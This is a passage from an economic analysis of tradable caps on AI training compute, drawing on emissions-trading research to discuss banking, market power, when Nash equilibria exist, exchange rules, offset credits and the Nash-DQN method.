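So even in equilibrium, actual use can exceed the cap. Carmona and Fehr describe the penalty as a safety valve. A safety valve is useful if the regulator mainly wants to limit costs. But if going over the cap could be dangerous, as some supporters of compute limits fear, the regulator would need a very high penalty or a way to stop the computation.

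Prices can also move sharply when firms learn how scarce allowances are. In April 2006, just before the EU announced emissions for 2005, firms realised they had more allowances than they needed, and Fehr reports that the price fell by €18. The penalty was then €40, so by the formula the chance of a shortage fell by 45 percentage points. The real fall was probably smaller, because a firm that paid the penalty still owed the missing allowance, so Fehr puts the cost of being a tonne short at the penalty plus the price of an allowance in the next period.

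*Sensitivity Analysis of Emissions Markets* (2024) summarizes Carmona, Fehr and Hinz as finding that the average cost of cutting emissions affects the price more than the volatility of that cost does. All of this depends on companies' attitudes to risk. Hinz and Novikov (2010) point out that the link with a planner's problem holds only if companies are indifferent to risk, but Carmona and colleagues report preliminary work in which most of their results also hold for one standard kind of risk aversion. Even so, a cautious developer might pay extra to avoid running out of quota, so a regulator couldn't infer the probability of a shortage directly from the price.

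### Keeping allowances for later

Banking links this year's price to next year's. Suppose the three developers face a cap of 18 this year and 12 next year. Without banking, the price would be 2 this year and 4 next year. With banking, anyone can buy an allowance at 2 and keep it until it is worth 4. If there is no interest, these purchases raise this year's price and lower next year's until both are 3. The developers save 3 allowances and use 15 units in each year, and their compute is worth 173 over the two years instead of 170. With interest at 10%, the price would rise by 10%, from about 2.86 this year to 3.14 next year.

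The existence proof still works with banking. Compute in each year counts as a separate good, and the single cap is replaced by a limit of 18 units in the first year and a limit of 30 over both years. If the caps were instead 12 units in the first year and 18 in the second, developers would want to borrow from the second year. If the rules forbid borrowing, the price stays at 4 in the first year and 2 in the second.

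Banking also keeps a surplus from driving the price to zero. In *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Equilibrium Pricing*, Shrivats, Firoozi and Jaimungal (2020) describe an earlier model with several compliance periods, where the allowance price is the value of a series of bets on total emissions. An allowance that nobody needs this year may still help a firm avoid a penalty in a later year. This helps explain why a surplus made EU allowances worthless in 2007, when firms couldn't carry them forward, but not in 2025.

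A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whether it is emitted this year or next. But if a compute cap is meant to slow AI development, the year in which developers use their allowances matters a great deal. In the example, banking raises compute in the second year from 12 units to 15.

### How close real markets came

The theory predicts that trading will meet the cap at the lowest possible cost. The United States tested this in 1995, when it began a market in sulphur dioxide allowances for power plants. The first phase covered the 110 dirtiest plants. From 2000 the market covered all fossil-fuel plants above 25 megawatts. It aimed to eventually limit emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level.

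*Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated what it would cost each generating unit to cut its emissions, then calculated the lowest total cost of reaching the emissions that actually occurred. The utilities spent $280 million more than this minimum in 1995 and $339 million more in 1996. The paper put the possible savings from trading in this phase at about $250 million a year, compared with a rule that held every plant to the same emission rate. So the companies seem to have saved nothing by trading in those two years.

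But the allowance price was about what the theory predicted. It was close to the cost of cutting one more ton in the cheapest solution, even though many utilities that could have gained from trading did not trade. The price can therefore be close to the predicted one while many companies are not making their best choice. Other rules were partly to blame. To protect coal miners' jobs, some state regulators agreed in advance that utilities could recover the cost of scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, but left it unclear whether they could recover other costs. In many states, a utility could not recover what it paid for allowances until it used them.

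Trading worked better later. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, studied 761 coal-fired units in 2002. They modelled how each unit chose its coal and whether it installed a scrubber, then predicted what it would have done under a uniform standard with the same total emissions. Compared with that standard, the market saved about $200 million that year. They consider this a lower bound, partly because it ignores the benefits of banking. They did not measure how far the market still was from the cheapest outcome.

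They also found that trading moved emissions from thinly populated western areas to the more densely populated East. Health damage across the whole programme was $2.1 billion higher than if each unit had kept to its own allocation, though this was only 1.8% of the total damage. The $2.1 billion can't be subtracted from the $200 million, which covers fewer plants. Montgomery's licences for each place would have put a price on the difference in damage between places, but the programme treated every ton alike. A market in raw compute would have the same weakness if some developers are more dangerous than others, because the allowances would go to whoever paid the most.

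Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, tested whether the initial allocation of allowances affects emissions. Some power producers lost free allowances when the EU changed its rules, and Zaklan compared the change in their emissions with the change at producers that the new rules did not affect in the same way. Emissions did not depend on the allocation, in the sector as a whole or among large emitters, because firms that lost free allowances bought more. Small emitters may have behaved differently, perhaps because of trading costs, but they emit too little to change the overall result. This supports the prediction that the initial allocation does not affect emissions, but the same result could occur even if firms spent more than necessary on cutting emissions.

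### Four assumptions

In the proof, each developer's payoff depends only on its own compute and the price. If developer 1 also loses money whenever developer 2 trains a better model, the sum of the B_i omits that loss. Developer 1 might then buy allowances just to keep them from developer 2.

Concavity requires that developers can use compute in small amounts and that each additional amount adds less value than the last. Bornstein and Bedi's formula for a model's loss has this property. Concavity fails for a training run that needs 10 units of compute and is worthless with 9.

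The cap also has to apply to developers' actual compute use. If developer 1 could use 7 units and report 5, it would have no reason to buy the two allowances from developer 3.

Finally, everyone has to treat the price as fixed, which is reasonable when there are many small companies. Shrivats and colleagues prove a version of this for a market in solar energy certificates. They work out the best strategies for an unlimited number of firms and show that if firms in a large but finite market use them, no firm could gain more than a small amount by switching. Welsh and Jaimungal chose not to use this method for Canada's offset market because that market has too few participants. The market for compute allowances could be smaller still. The example has only three developers, and developer 1 is the only buyer.

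## Does a Nash equilibrium exist when a few developers can move the price?

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. If only these five had to hold allowances, OpenAI would make up 28% of the market and SpaceXAI, the smallest, 10%. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

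A cap on all AI compute would cover a less concentrated market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working AI compute at roughly 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents and estimates that the five developers probably used less than half of it. But the market could become more concentrated quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined share of 20% and that share grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years.

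Which companies are large traders also depends on who has to hold the allowances. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a cap on chip owners would create a different small group of large traders than a cap on developers.

Companies of this size would know that their own trades move the price, so the existence proof for price-takers doesn't apply to them. A Nash equilibrium still exists in many such markets, but not all, and how much the companies trade depends heavily on the rules of the exchange.

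### One developer that moves the price

Hahn (1984) introduced the standard model in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*. One large firm chooses how many permits to use, knowing how the price will respond, and every other firm takes the price as given.

Consider again the three developers who share 15 allowances, 5 each, and to whom another unit of compute is worth 10 − x_1, 8 − x_2 and 6 − x_3. Suppose only developer 1 is strategic. At price p, developers 2 and 3 want 14 − 2p units between them, and developer 1 leaves them 15 − x_1. The market clears when these are equal, so

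p = (x_1 − 1)/2.

Each unit that developer 1 uses therefore raises the price by a half. It pays that increase on every allowance it buys, x_1 − e_1 in all, where e_1 is the number it starts with. It stops when

10 − x_1 = p + ½(x_1 − e_1).

Substituting for p gives x_1 = 5.25 + e_1/4. The results depend on the initial allocation:

| Developer 1 starts with | It uses | It trades | Price | Total value lost |
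|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | buys 5.25 | 2.125 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 6.5 | buys 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.19 |
| 7 | 7 | nothing | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.75 | sells 2.25 | 3.375 | 0.42 |

With 5 allowances, developer 1 buys fewer than a price-taker would, which lowers the price and leaves it 0.25 better off. With 10, it sells allowances but holds some back to raise the price. With 7, it starts with what a price-taker in its position would use, so it has nothing to buy or sell and gains nothing by moving the price.

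So a developer's market power depends on how much it wants to trade, not simply on its size. The initial allocation also now affects how much compute developers use, which it didn't in the price-taking model. A regulator could in principle remove the distortion by giving developer 1 exactly 7 allowances, but to find that number it would have to know what compute is worth to all three companies. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, adds that a regulator with this knowledge would still face political pressure over the allocation.

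The row for 0 allowances represents an auction of the whole cap, where every developer has to buy all the allowances it uses. Developer 1 then has the most to gain from a low price, and the loss is about 2.7% of the total value of 86.5. Christoph and the AI Futures Project both propose auctions. The comparison doesn't show that auctions are worse, since free allocation can also go badly wrong, but a large developer at an auction has a strong reason to bid for less than it wants.

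In an earlier doctoral thesis, Hahn (1981) tried to estimate the efficiency loss in a planned market for sulphur emissions around Los Angeles, assuming that one electricity utility would be the only buyer. The utility ended up with 20–44% of the permits, depending on the air quality target and the supply of natural gas. The loss ranged from zero to 10%, and it changed greatly with small changes in the assumed costs.

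An equilibrium exists in this model if the price responds continuously. Developer 1 chooses from a closed range of quantities, a continuous payoff has a maximum on such a range, and the price-takers then adjust to that choice. Existence is harder to prove with a second strategic developer, because each one's best choice then depends on the other's.

### Two developers that move the price

Now let developers 1 and 2 both be strategic, while developer 3 still takes the price as given. Developer 3 ends up with 15 − x_1 − x_2 units, and the price equals what another unit is worth to it:

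p = 6 − (15 − x_1 − x_2) = x_1 + x_2 − 9.

An extra unit used by either large developer now raises the price by 1. Developer 1 stops when 10 − x_1 = p + (x_1 − 5), and developer 2 when 8 − x_2 = p + (x_2 − 5). After substituting for p, these become

3x_1 + x_2 = 24 and x_1 + 3x_2 = 22.

The solution is x_1 = 6.25 and x_2 = 5.25, which leaves 3.5 units for developer 3 at a price of 2.5. This is a Nash equilibrium between the two large developers because neither can do better by changing its own use while the other's stays fixed. Two straight lines with different slopes cross only once, so there is no other equilibrium in which all three use some compute and the price is positive.

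The compute is now worth 86.0625 in total instead of 86.5, a loss of about 0.5%. The loss is larger relative to the gains from trade, because most of the 86.5 would exist without any trade. Trading under price-taking adds only 4, and market power eliminates 11% of that. Developer 3's payoff falls from 19.5 to about 18.6, while the other two gain slightly.

The model works less well when the group of price-takers is small. Montero gives an example with two large polluters, one that starts with all the permits it could use and one that starts with none. If the group of price-takers is as big as either firm, the two large firms trade half as much as they should. If the group is a thousandth of that size, they trade almost nothing, and cutting pollution costs twice as much as it would if they bargained with each other. A tiny group can absorb extra permits only at a very different price, so each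 large firm avoids trading to keep from moving the price against itself.

Godal's *Strategic markets in property rights without price-takers* found the same pattern in simulations of carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol among 20 countries and the European Union, which traded as a single bloc. When all of them took the price as given, a ton of carbon cost $141 and they traded 505 million tons a year. When the United States alone acted strategically, the price fell to about $85. Trade shrank as more of them acted strategically, and it had almost disappeared by the time Iceland was the only price-taker left. Total costs were then about four times as high as with price-taking. Even Australia, which made about 1% of all purchases under price-taking, had a large effect when it began to act strategically, because by then it was big compared with the remaining price-takers.

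This is a concern for a cap on frontier developers, because the model requires a company in the role of developer 3, and there is no obvious candidate among five companies that each have at least a tenth of the compute.

### What an existence theorem requires

The two-developer example has an equilibrium because the equations happen to have a solution. A general theorem gives conditions under which one must exist. Gérard Debreu, Irving Glicksberg and Ky Fan each published a version in 1952. In the form that matters here, a game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies if

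- it has a finite number of players;
- each player chooses from a convex, closed and bounded set, which for a single quantity means a range with both ends included and no gaps;
- each payoff is continuous in everybody's choices;
- each payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own choice, so that it never falls and then rises again as the player chooses more.

An allowance market has a finite number of developers, so the number of players doesn't prevent an equilibrium from existing. The range of choices has no gaps if developers can use compute in any amount, but that may not be true for large training runs.

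The range must also not depend on what the others do. In the example, developers 1 and 2 could together try to use more than the cap of 15 units, and no price would then clear the market. Limiting developer 1 to 8 units and developer 2 to 7 prevents this without affecting the equilibrium.

Continuity holds because a small change in x_1 or x_2 changes the price only a little. It fails under some exchanges' rules, such as those of trading posts when nobody bids.

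Quasi-concavity is harder to guarantee. In the example, one more unit changes developer 1's payoff by 24 − 3x_1 − x_2, which falls steadily as x_1 rises, so the payoff has one peak. In general, the slope of a strategic developer's payoff changes at the rate

B_i'' − 2p' − p''(x_i − e_i),

where p' is how much the price rises with each unit the developer uses and p'' is how fast p' itself changes. If the price-takers' demand is a straight line, p'' is zero and the expression is negative. If their demand is curved, the last term can be positive and outweigh the others, even when every B_i is concave. This is why Godal concludes that the usual assumptions about costs are neither necessary nor sufficient for an equilibrium in this model.

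A small example, which is not Godal's, shows how an equilibrium can fail to exist. A developer that has stopped training models has 12 allowances and no use for them. It chooses how many to sell but must sell at least 2. A group of small price-taking companies needs a few allowances badly and would use many more at a low price. If the group already has t allowances, another is worth 27 − 9t to it up to t = 2, and 11 − t after that. One large buyer can use up to 2 allowances, each worth 12 to it. Nobody values an extra allowance more than the one before.

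If the buyer takes 2 units, the seller earns the most by selling 2.5 units in total, at a price of 22.5. But at that level of sales the buyer would rather take half a unit, which brings the price down to 9. If the buyer takes half a unit, the seller does better by selling 5.75 units at a price of 5.75. The buyer then wants 2 units again, and the cycle repeats.

No other pair of choices is stable either. When the buyer buys less than 1 unit, the seller sells at least 5.5, and the buyer then wants 2. When the buyer buys more than 1 unit, the seller sells at most 2.5, and the buyer then wants at most 0.5. When the buyer buys exactly 1 unit, the seller earns 36 whether it sells 2 or 6, but either way the buyer wants to change its purchase.

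Hahn's thesis notes that two large firms have an equilibrium, and possibly several, if each firm's best response changes continuously with the other's choice. Here the seller's best response jumps from 6 units to 2 as the buyer's purchases pass 1 unit, and there is no equilibrium in pure strategies. Glicksberg's theorem still guarantees one in mixed strategies because the payoffs are continuous. The seller would have to choose at random between large and small sales, so even someone who knew every company's costs could not predict the price.

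### A shared cap without a market

A regulator could also cap total compute without allowing trade. Suppose two developers share a cap of 10 units. If developer i already uses x_i units, another unit is worth 8 − x_i to it, so each developer would like 8 units.

Every split that uses up the 10-unit limit and gives neither developer more than 8 units is a generalised Nash equilibrium. These splits range from (2, 8) to (8, 2). It is therefore easy to show that an equilibrium exists, but because there are so many, the theory predicts almost nothing about who gets the compute.

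In practice, whoever moves first might determine the outcome. Boyd, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Models for Asymmetric, Non-cooperative Games on Line Graphs*, study this problem on rivers, where upstream users take what they want and downstream users get the rest. They propose a market in which downstream users pay upstream users to release water. The same reasoning applies to compute. If developer 1 builds its data centres first and takes 8 units, moving to (5, 5) would cost it 4.5 and be worth 13.5 to developer 2, so any payment from developer 2 between those amounts would leave both better off.

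In a 1965 paper, *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, J. B. Rosen offered a way to pick one equilibrium. Rosen first proved that an equilibrium exists under a shared limit if each player's payoff is continuous and is concave in that player's own choice, and if the permitted combinations of choices form a convex, closed and bounded set. A cap on total compute meets the condition on combinations, because the average of two permitted combinations never exceeds the cap.

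Rosen then gave each player i a positive weight r_i and looked for an equilibrium in which the players' Lagrange multipliers on the shared limit are all linked by

λ_i = λ/r_i

for a single number λ. This is a normalised equilibrium. In the example, developer i's multiplier is what another unit would be worth to it, 8 − x_i. Equal weights make the multipliers equal, which selects (5, 5) with a common multiplier of 3. If developer 2's weight is twice developer 1's, the answer is (4, 6), with multipliers of 4 and 2.

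Rosen also proved that there is only one normalised equilibrium for each set of weights if the payoffs satisfy a stricter form of concavity. When payoffs depend only on a developer's own compute, as they do here, this condition holds if each extra unit is worth strictly less than the one before. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing them amounts to deciding how much each developer's gains count.

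With equal weights, the common multiplier acts as a price. If a regulator charged 3 per unit, each of the two developers would choose 5 units without a quota. For the three developers with a cap of 15, equal weights give 7, 5 and 3 units and a multiplier of 3, the same as the price-taking equilibrium. But developers face this price only if somebody charges it. If the two developers have to find the price by trading with each other, both know they can move it, and there is nobody else to clear the market. The outcome then depends on the rules of the exchange.

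### How the trading rules change the answer

One approach is to let only the sellers be strategic. Moreno-Bromberg and Taschini (2018), in *Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption*, consider firms that have spare permits at the end of a period and must decide how many to offer. Firms that are short of permits will pay anything below the penalty, so they always ask for everything they need. If D is the number of permits they need, S the number on offer and P the penalty, the price is

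P × exp(S²/(S² − D²)).

The price equals the penalty when nobody offers permits and falls to zero as the offers approach D. A seller therefore chooses between selling a few permits at a high price and selling many at a low one.

Moreno-Bromberg and Taschini prove that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. They first show that each seller's revenue has a single peak, whatever the others offer, and that the position of the peak moves continuously with those offers. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is a set of offers in which each seller's offer is a best response to the others'. They argue that this equilibrium is unique because the equations for all the sellers' peaks have only one joint solution.

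The formula predicts that a single seller with plenty of permits would offer about 52% of what buyers need, at a price equal to 69% of the penalty. Two such sellers would together offer 62% at 54% of the penalty, and ten would offer 80% at 17%.

In this equilibrium, the market doesn't clear in the usual sense. The exchange matches orders at random, and some buyers get no permits even though they would pay more than the going price. The proof also depends on a price formula that Moreno-Bromberg and Taschini chose for its convenient shape, so it doesn't show that a market with strategic buyers would have an equilibrium. Moreno-Bromberg and Taschini suggest that sellers kept the EU price well above zero for months after the crash of April 2006 by holding back permits. If there was still some chance of a shortage, that would also explain the prices, without any market power.

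Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the trading post, a rule that lets everyone be strategic. *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation* (Plaut, 2019) describes a version in which people bid for a fixed supply of several goods. Each person gets a share of a good equal to their share of the bids on it, so the total bid on a good acts as its price.

This version can fail to have an equilibrium when a good is so plentiful that its price should be zero. Suppose a regulator sold 30 allowances this way to developers that want only 24. A developer with more than it needs could always save money by bidding a little less, but if nobody bid anything, nobody would get any allowances. There is no smallest positive bid, so no set of bids is stable. The problem arises because a developer's share is discontinuous at zero and can jump from everything to nothing when its bid gets there. A minimum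 bid removes the problem, and Plaut reports that earlier researchers used one to restore existence. A regulator that used such an auction for compute would need a minimum bid in case it set the cap too high.

In a two-sided trading post, sellers put allowances into a pool and buyers put in money. Each buyer receives allowances in proportion to its money, and each seller receives money in proportion to its allowances. No trade is always an equilibrium, because if nobody else trades, a seller or buyer gets nothing for what it puts in.

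If each of the three developers must choose between buying and selling, the only equilibrium is one with no trade, because one side of the market has a single member. A lone buyer gets the whole pool of quotas however little it pays, so it keeps reducing its bid. A lone seller likewise keeps reducing the quantity it offers, since it gets all the money regardless. The rules therefore guarantee an equilibrium, but the developers lose all the gains from trade in it.

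*Strategic trade in pollution permits* (Dickson and MacKenzie, 2016) models a permit market as a game in which every firm can influence the price, and whether a firm buys or sells is part of the outcome. This suits compute better than a model that assigns those roles in advance, because a developer might sell allowances one year and need more the next.

Developers could instead submit schedules that state how many allowances they would buy or sell at each price. An exchange would add up the schedules and announce the price at which purchases equal sales. *Bilateral Oligopoly, Private Information, and Pollution Permit Markets* (Malueg and Yates, 2009) analyses such a market. As Montero explains, each schedule is a straight line with a fixed slope, which a firm can only shift up or down. This market has exactly one equilibrium, in which buyers understate what they want and sellers overstate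 what they need to keep, so they trade too little.

This rule does much better than the trading post for the three developers. With N developers whose schedules all have a slope of one allowance per unit of price, trading one more allowance moves the price by 1/(N − 1). Each developer accounts for this and trades (N − 1)/N of what a price-taker would. Developer 1 therefore buys 1⅓ allowances instead of 2, and developer 3 sells 1⅓. Since both sides cut back by the same proportion, the price stays at 3. The developers keep 89% of the gains from trade.

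Montero doubts that this result is robust, because real bidders could change the slope of their schedules as well as the height. Montero expects many equilibria in that case, including the price-taking one, because the economist Paul Milgrom had shown this for a similar kind of auction. A regulator who saw prices that didn't match costs would then be unable to tell whether the initial allocation had caused this or the companies had settled on a bad equilibrium.

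Godal tries another design that needs no price-takers. Each country first decides how many permits to bring to a common pool, and the pool then divides them at a single price. A strategic buyer brings more permits than it has, to push the price down, and makes up the difference by cutting its own emissions. When several countries are strategic, this design leads to more trade than the standard model. But the payoffs may again lack the shape needed to guarantee an equilibrium, and Godal assumes that one exists.

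### What changes with more traders

As the number of traders grows, the equilibria of both trading posts and schedules approach the price-taking result, according to Plaut and Montero. The two approach it at very different speeds. Suppose half the developers value another allowance at 10 − x and the other half at 6 − x, where x is the number they hold, and each starts with 5. Price-takers would trade 2 allowances each at a price of 3.

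In a two-sided trading post with n buyers and n sellers, a buyer who puts in more money raises the price of everything it buys. If each developer trades y allowances at price p, a buyer stops adding money when (5 − y)(1 − 1/n) = p. A seller lowers the price by offering more, so it stops when 1 + y = p(1 − 1/n). With two developers on each side, the price is 2.4 and each developer trades only 0.2 allowances.

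| Number of developers | Each trades, trading post | Each trades, schedules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1.69 | 1.90 |
| 200 | 1.97 | 1.99 |

The choice of rules hardly matters with 200 developers, but with four, the developers get 94% of the possible gains under one set of rules and 19% under the other. A regulator has little control over the number of frontier developers, but it can choose the trading rules.

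These calculations assume that companies exploit their position perfectly, but volunteers in a laboratory did not. Schnier, Doyle and colleagues (2014), in *Bilateral Oligopoly in Pollution Permit Markets*, had volunteers trade under the schedule rule. The volunteers saw that they could gain by misstating what they wanted, but did so less than the theory predicts. AI developers with billions of dollars at stake would probably calculate more carefully. Yates, Doyle and colleagues (2013), in *Market power, private information, and the optimal scale of pollution permit markets*, applied similar theory to water pollution in North Carolina's Neuse River and found that the market's performance depended little on its structure.

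## What changes when firms can also earn offset credits?

In the markets described so far, a firm that needed more allowances had to buy them from another firm. With offset credits, it can also pay for a project, such as capturing methane from a landfill, and receive new credits from the regulator. At each moment it has to decide whether to pay a lump sum for a project or rely on trading. Unlike a trade, a project adds to the supply of allowances, which lowers the price for every buyer, including rivals that paid nothing towards the project.

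Offset projects also come in fixed sizes, which can leave a market with no price-taking equilibrium. Suppose the three developers with 15 allowances can also buy credits from two outside companies. This example leaves aside what would count as an offset for compute. Each company can run one project, which costs 4.5 and yields 2 credits, or 2.25 per credit. At price p the developers together want 24 − 3p units, so the price is 3 with no projects, 2⅓ with one and 1⅔ with two.

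Each credit costs 2.25 to make. If the companies take the price as given, no price balances supply and demand. At any price above 2.25 both companies build, and the price falls to 1⅔. At any price below 2.25 neither builds, and the price rises back to 3. At exactly 2.25 the developers want 2.25 credits, but the companies can only supply 0, 2 or 4.

If the companies take account of their effect on the price, there are three Nash equilibria. A company that builds alone makes a profit of about 0.17, but if both build, each loses about 1.17. So in one equilibrium only the first company builds, and in another only the second does. In the third, each builds with probability one eighth and breaks even on average.

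### A game at every step

Welsh and Jaimungal study this kind of choice in a market that runs over time, modelled on Canada's. Two firms have exceeded their emissions limits, and each needs R credits by a compliance date T. A firm that ends up with x credits pays

π × max(R − x, 0),

so every missing credit costs the same penalty π. At each of 100 points in time, a firm decides whether to pay c for a project that yields ξ credits. It can buy or sell credits whether or not it invests.

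The credit price p follows a formula that Welsh and Jaimungal chose in advance. Over a short time dt it changes by

dp = (π − p)/(T − t) dt + σ dW,

and each project lowers it by a further ηξ. The first term pulls the price towards the penalty, more and more strongly as the deadline approaches. The second adds random noise, and σ sets its size. The price therefore always ends at π. This in effect assumes a shortage, since the price would end at zero if there were credits to spare.

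To decide how fast to trade, a firm compares the price with V_x, the value to it of one more credit, given everything it might do later. Buying at rate v gains it vV_x and costs vp, plus a trading cost of κv²/2 that discourages sudden large trades. The best rate is

v = (V_x − p)/κ,

and a negative answer means that the firm should sell. In the main example κ is 0.03. If a credit is worth 2.50 to the firm and the price is 2.38, it buys at a rate of 4 credits a year, which is only a third of a credit over the one month in the example.

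Whether to invest depends on what the other firm does, because either firm's project changes the price for both. At each step there are four possible outcomes:

| | Firm 2 only trades | Firm 2 invests |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 only trades | No new credits, and no extra fall in price | Firm 2 pays c_2 for ξ_2 credits, and the price falls by ηξ_2 |
| Firm 1 invests | Firm 1 pays c_1 for ξ_1 credits, and the price falls by ηξ_1 | Both pay and receive credits, and the price falls by η(ξ_1 + ξ_2) |

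Welsh and Jaimungal solve the game backwards from the deadline, when each firm's payoff is just its penalty. One step earlier, for every combination of price and the two firms' holdings, they calculate each firm's expected payoff in each of the four outcomes. They then find a Nash equilibrium of that small game. Welsh and Jaimungal use the equilibrium payoffs as the values for the step before, and repeat the process back to the start of the month.

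Each of these small games has two players with two choices each, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, though possibly only a mixed one. There may be several equilibria, as there are with the two outside companies, and the choice among them affects the values at every earlier step. The published algorithm has no rule for making that choice.

### Savings of less than 1%

In the main example, each firm needs 5 credits within a month and pays 2.50 for each one it lacks. A project costs 0.25 and yields a tenth of a credit. Welsh and Jaimungal simulated 5,000 price paths for each case, with these results:

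| Case | Average outcome | Paying the full penalty | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | −12.464 | −12.50 | 0.3% |
| Two equal firms, each | −12.393 | −12.50 | 0.9% |
| Firm with small projects, facing one with large projects | −12.376 | −12.50 | 1.0% |
| Firm with large projects, facing one with small projects | −12.387 | −12.50 | 0.9% |

Even in the worst 5% of simulations, the two equal firms did slightly better on average than if they had paid the full penalty. With two monthly deadlines and higher trading costs, the savings fell to about 0.4%.

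They are this small because a project costs 2.50 per credit, the same as the penalty, so investing saves a firm nothing directly. The firm gains only because its projects push the price down, which lets it buy other credits cheaply. The two equal firms each made about 4.4 credits, mostly from projects at the start, and then began to buy.

A firm on its own made about 4.7 credits. Each credit lowers the price by 0.05, so the firm would lower it by at most 0.24, and only if none of the fall wore off. Two firms together would lower it by about 0.44, so each benefits from the other's projects as well as its own.

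But the model doesn't include anyone who sells the cheap credits. Two identical firms with the same holdings always want to trade in the same direction, so they can't be trading with each other. If they could only trade with each other, they would save nothing as a pair. Suppose they need R credits between them and make G. They spend πG on projects and pay at least π(R − G) in penalties, for a total of at least πR, the full penalty. Any payments between them cancel out. All the savings in the table therefore come at the expense of an outside seller who keeps supplying credits for less than they cost to make.

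### Why the method stops at a few firms

The backward method needs a value for every combination of the firms' holdings. If each firm can hold 50 different levels of credits, there are 2,500 combinations for two firms, 6.25 million for four, and about 3.9 × 10^13 for eight.

With eight firms, each small game also has 2^8 = 256 outcomes, compared with four for two firms. A computer that solved a million of these games a second would need more than a year to solve all the games for one price at one moment.

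Welsh and colleagues therefore approximate the equilibrium with neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes by trial and error. A network can estimate a firm's payoff for any combination of holdings, including those not used in training, so there is no need to store every combination. They justify the approximation by describing the exact problem as NP-complete, although the usual classification is PPAD.

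### How Nash-DQN works

The method, Nash-DQN, comes from *Deep Q-Learning for Nash Equilibria* (Casgrain, Ning and Jaimungal, 2019). In the offset market, its neural networks take the time, the credit price and each firm's credit holdings as inputs. They output a trading rate and a probability of investing for each firm.

Let V_i be what firm i expects to get from now on if everyone plays the equilibrium. Let U_i be what it expects if the firms take some other set of actions now and return to the equilibrium afterwards. The difference between them, U_i − V_i, is called the advantage. With two firms and one action each, Nash-DQN assumes that firm 1's advantage has the form

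−k(a_1 − μ_1)² − m(a_1 − μ_1)(a_2 − μ_2) − n(a_2 − μ_2)² + h(a_2 − μ_2).

Here a_1 and a_2 are the two firms' actions, and k must be positive. The networks output μ_1, μ_2 and all the other coefficients, which change with time, the price and the firms' holdings.

If firm 2 chooses μ_2, every term except the first disappears, and firm 1 does best by choosing μ_1. The same applies to firm 2 when firm 1 chooses μ_1, so μ_1 and μ_2 are automatically a Nash equilibrium of the approximate game. Instead of searching for an equilibrium, the computer has to learn an approximation that matches the real game.

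Training repeats the following steps 20,000 times:

1. Choose 256 random situations, each with a time, a price and holdings for every firm.
2. Have each firm take its current equilibrium action plus some random noise, so that the networks also learn about other actions. The noise shrinks as training goes on.
3. Simulate what happens next and record each firm's immediate payoff.
4. Compare U_i with that payoff plus V_i in the new situation. If the networks were accurate, the two would agree on average.
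5. Adjust the networks to reduce the squared difference.

In step 5, Welsh and colleagues also penalise the networks whenever the firms' purchases and sales don't balance. This encourages the market to clear but doesn't force it to.

An older method, Nash-Q learning, finds an equilibrium of the estimated game in each situation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Nash-Q can fail to converge when a game has several equilibria, because different firms may assume different ones. Nash-DQN avoids this problem because its quadratic form allows only one equilibrium, apart from special cases. But if the real game has several, as with the two outside companies, Nash-DQN does not reveal the others.

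The quadratic form is also a poor fit for the decision to invest. If a firm invests with probability q, its expected payoff is q times what it gets by investing plus (1 − q) times what it gets otherwise. This is linear in q, so the firm should always invest, never invest, or be indifferent. The quadratic approximation must have a single peak, so a learned probability of 50% may not mean that the firm is indifferent.

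### Four firms and eight firms

In the smaller experiment, four firms each need 25 credits a year for two years. The penalty is $50 per missing credit, so a firm that did nothing would pay $2,500. Projects again cost exactly as much per credit as the penalty, but their sizes differ. There are 24 decision points a year, and each new credit lowers the price by 50 cents. After training, Welsh and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations and found these averages over the two years:

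| Firm | Credits per project | Credits made | Credits bought, net | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 48.68 | −28.82 | $2,092 |
| Two | 1.5 | 0 | 12.79 | $2,132 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 16.02 | $2,023 |
| Four | 0.5 | 24.00 | 0.18 | $1,932 |

Firm One invests about half the time and sells more than half of its credits to firms Two and Three. Firm Four invests at every opportunity and hardly trades. According to the paper's discussion, all four firms generate credits, but its results list zero for firms Two and Three. Together the firms offset 36.3% of their excess emissions and pay the penalty on the rest.

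The larger experiment has eight firms with different requirements:

| Firms | Credits needed per year | Credits per project | Credits made, each | Credits bought, each | Cost, each | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One and Two | 40 | 3 | about 71.6 | −11.53 | about $2,708 | $4,000 |
| Three | 30 | 2.5 | 61.94 | −12.47 | $1,910 | $3,000 |
| Four | 30 | 2 | 47.02 | 10.57 | $1,694 | $3,000 |
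| Five and Six | 20 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.92 | $1,746 | $2,000 |
| Seven and Eight | 10 | 1 | 0 | 4.50 | $833 | $1,000 |

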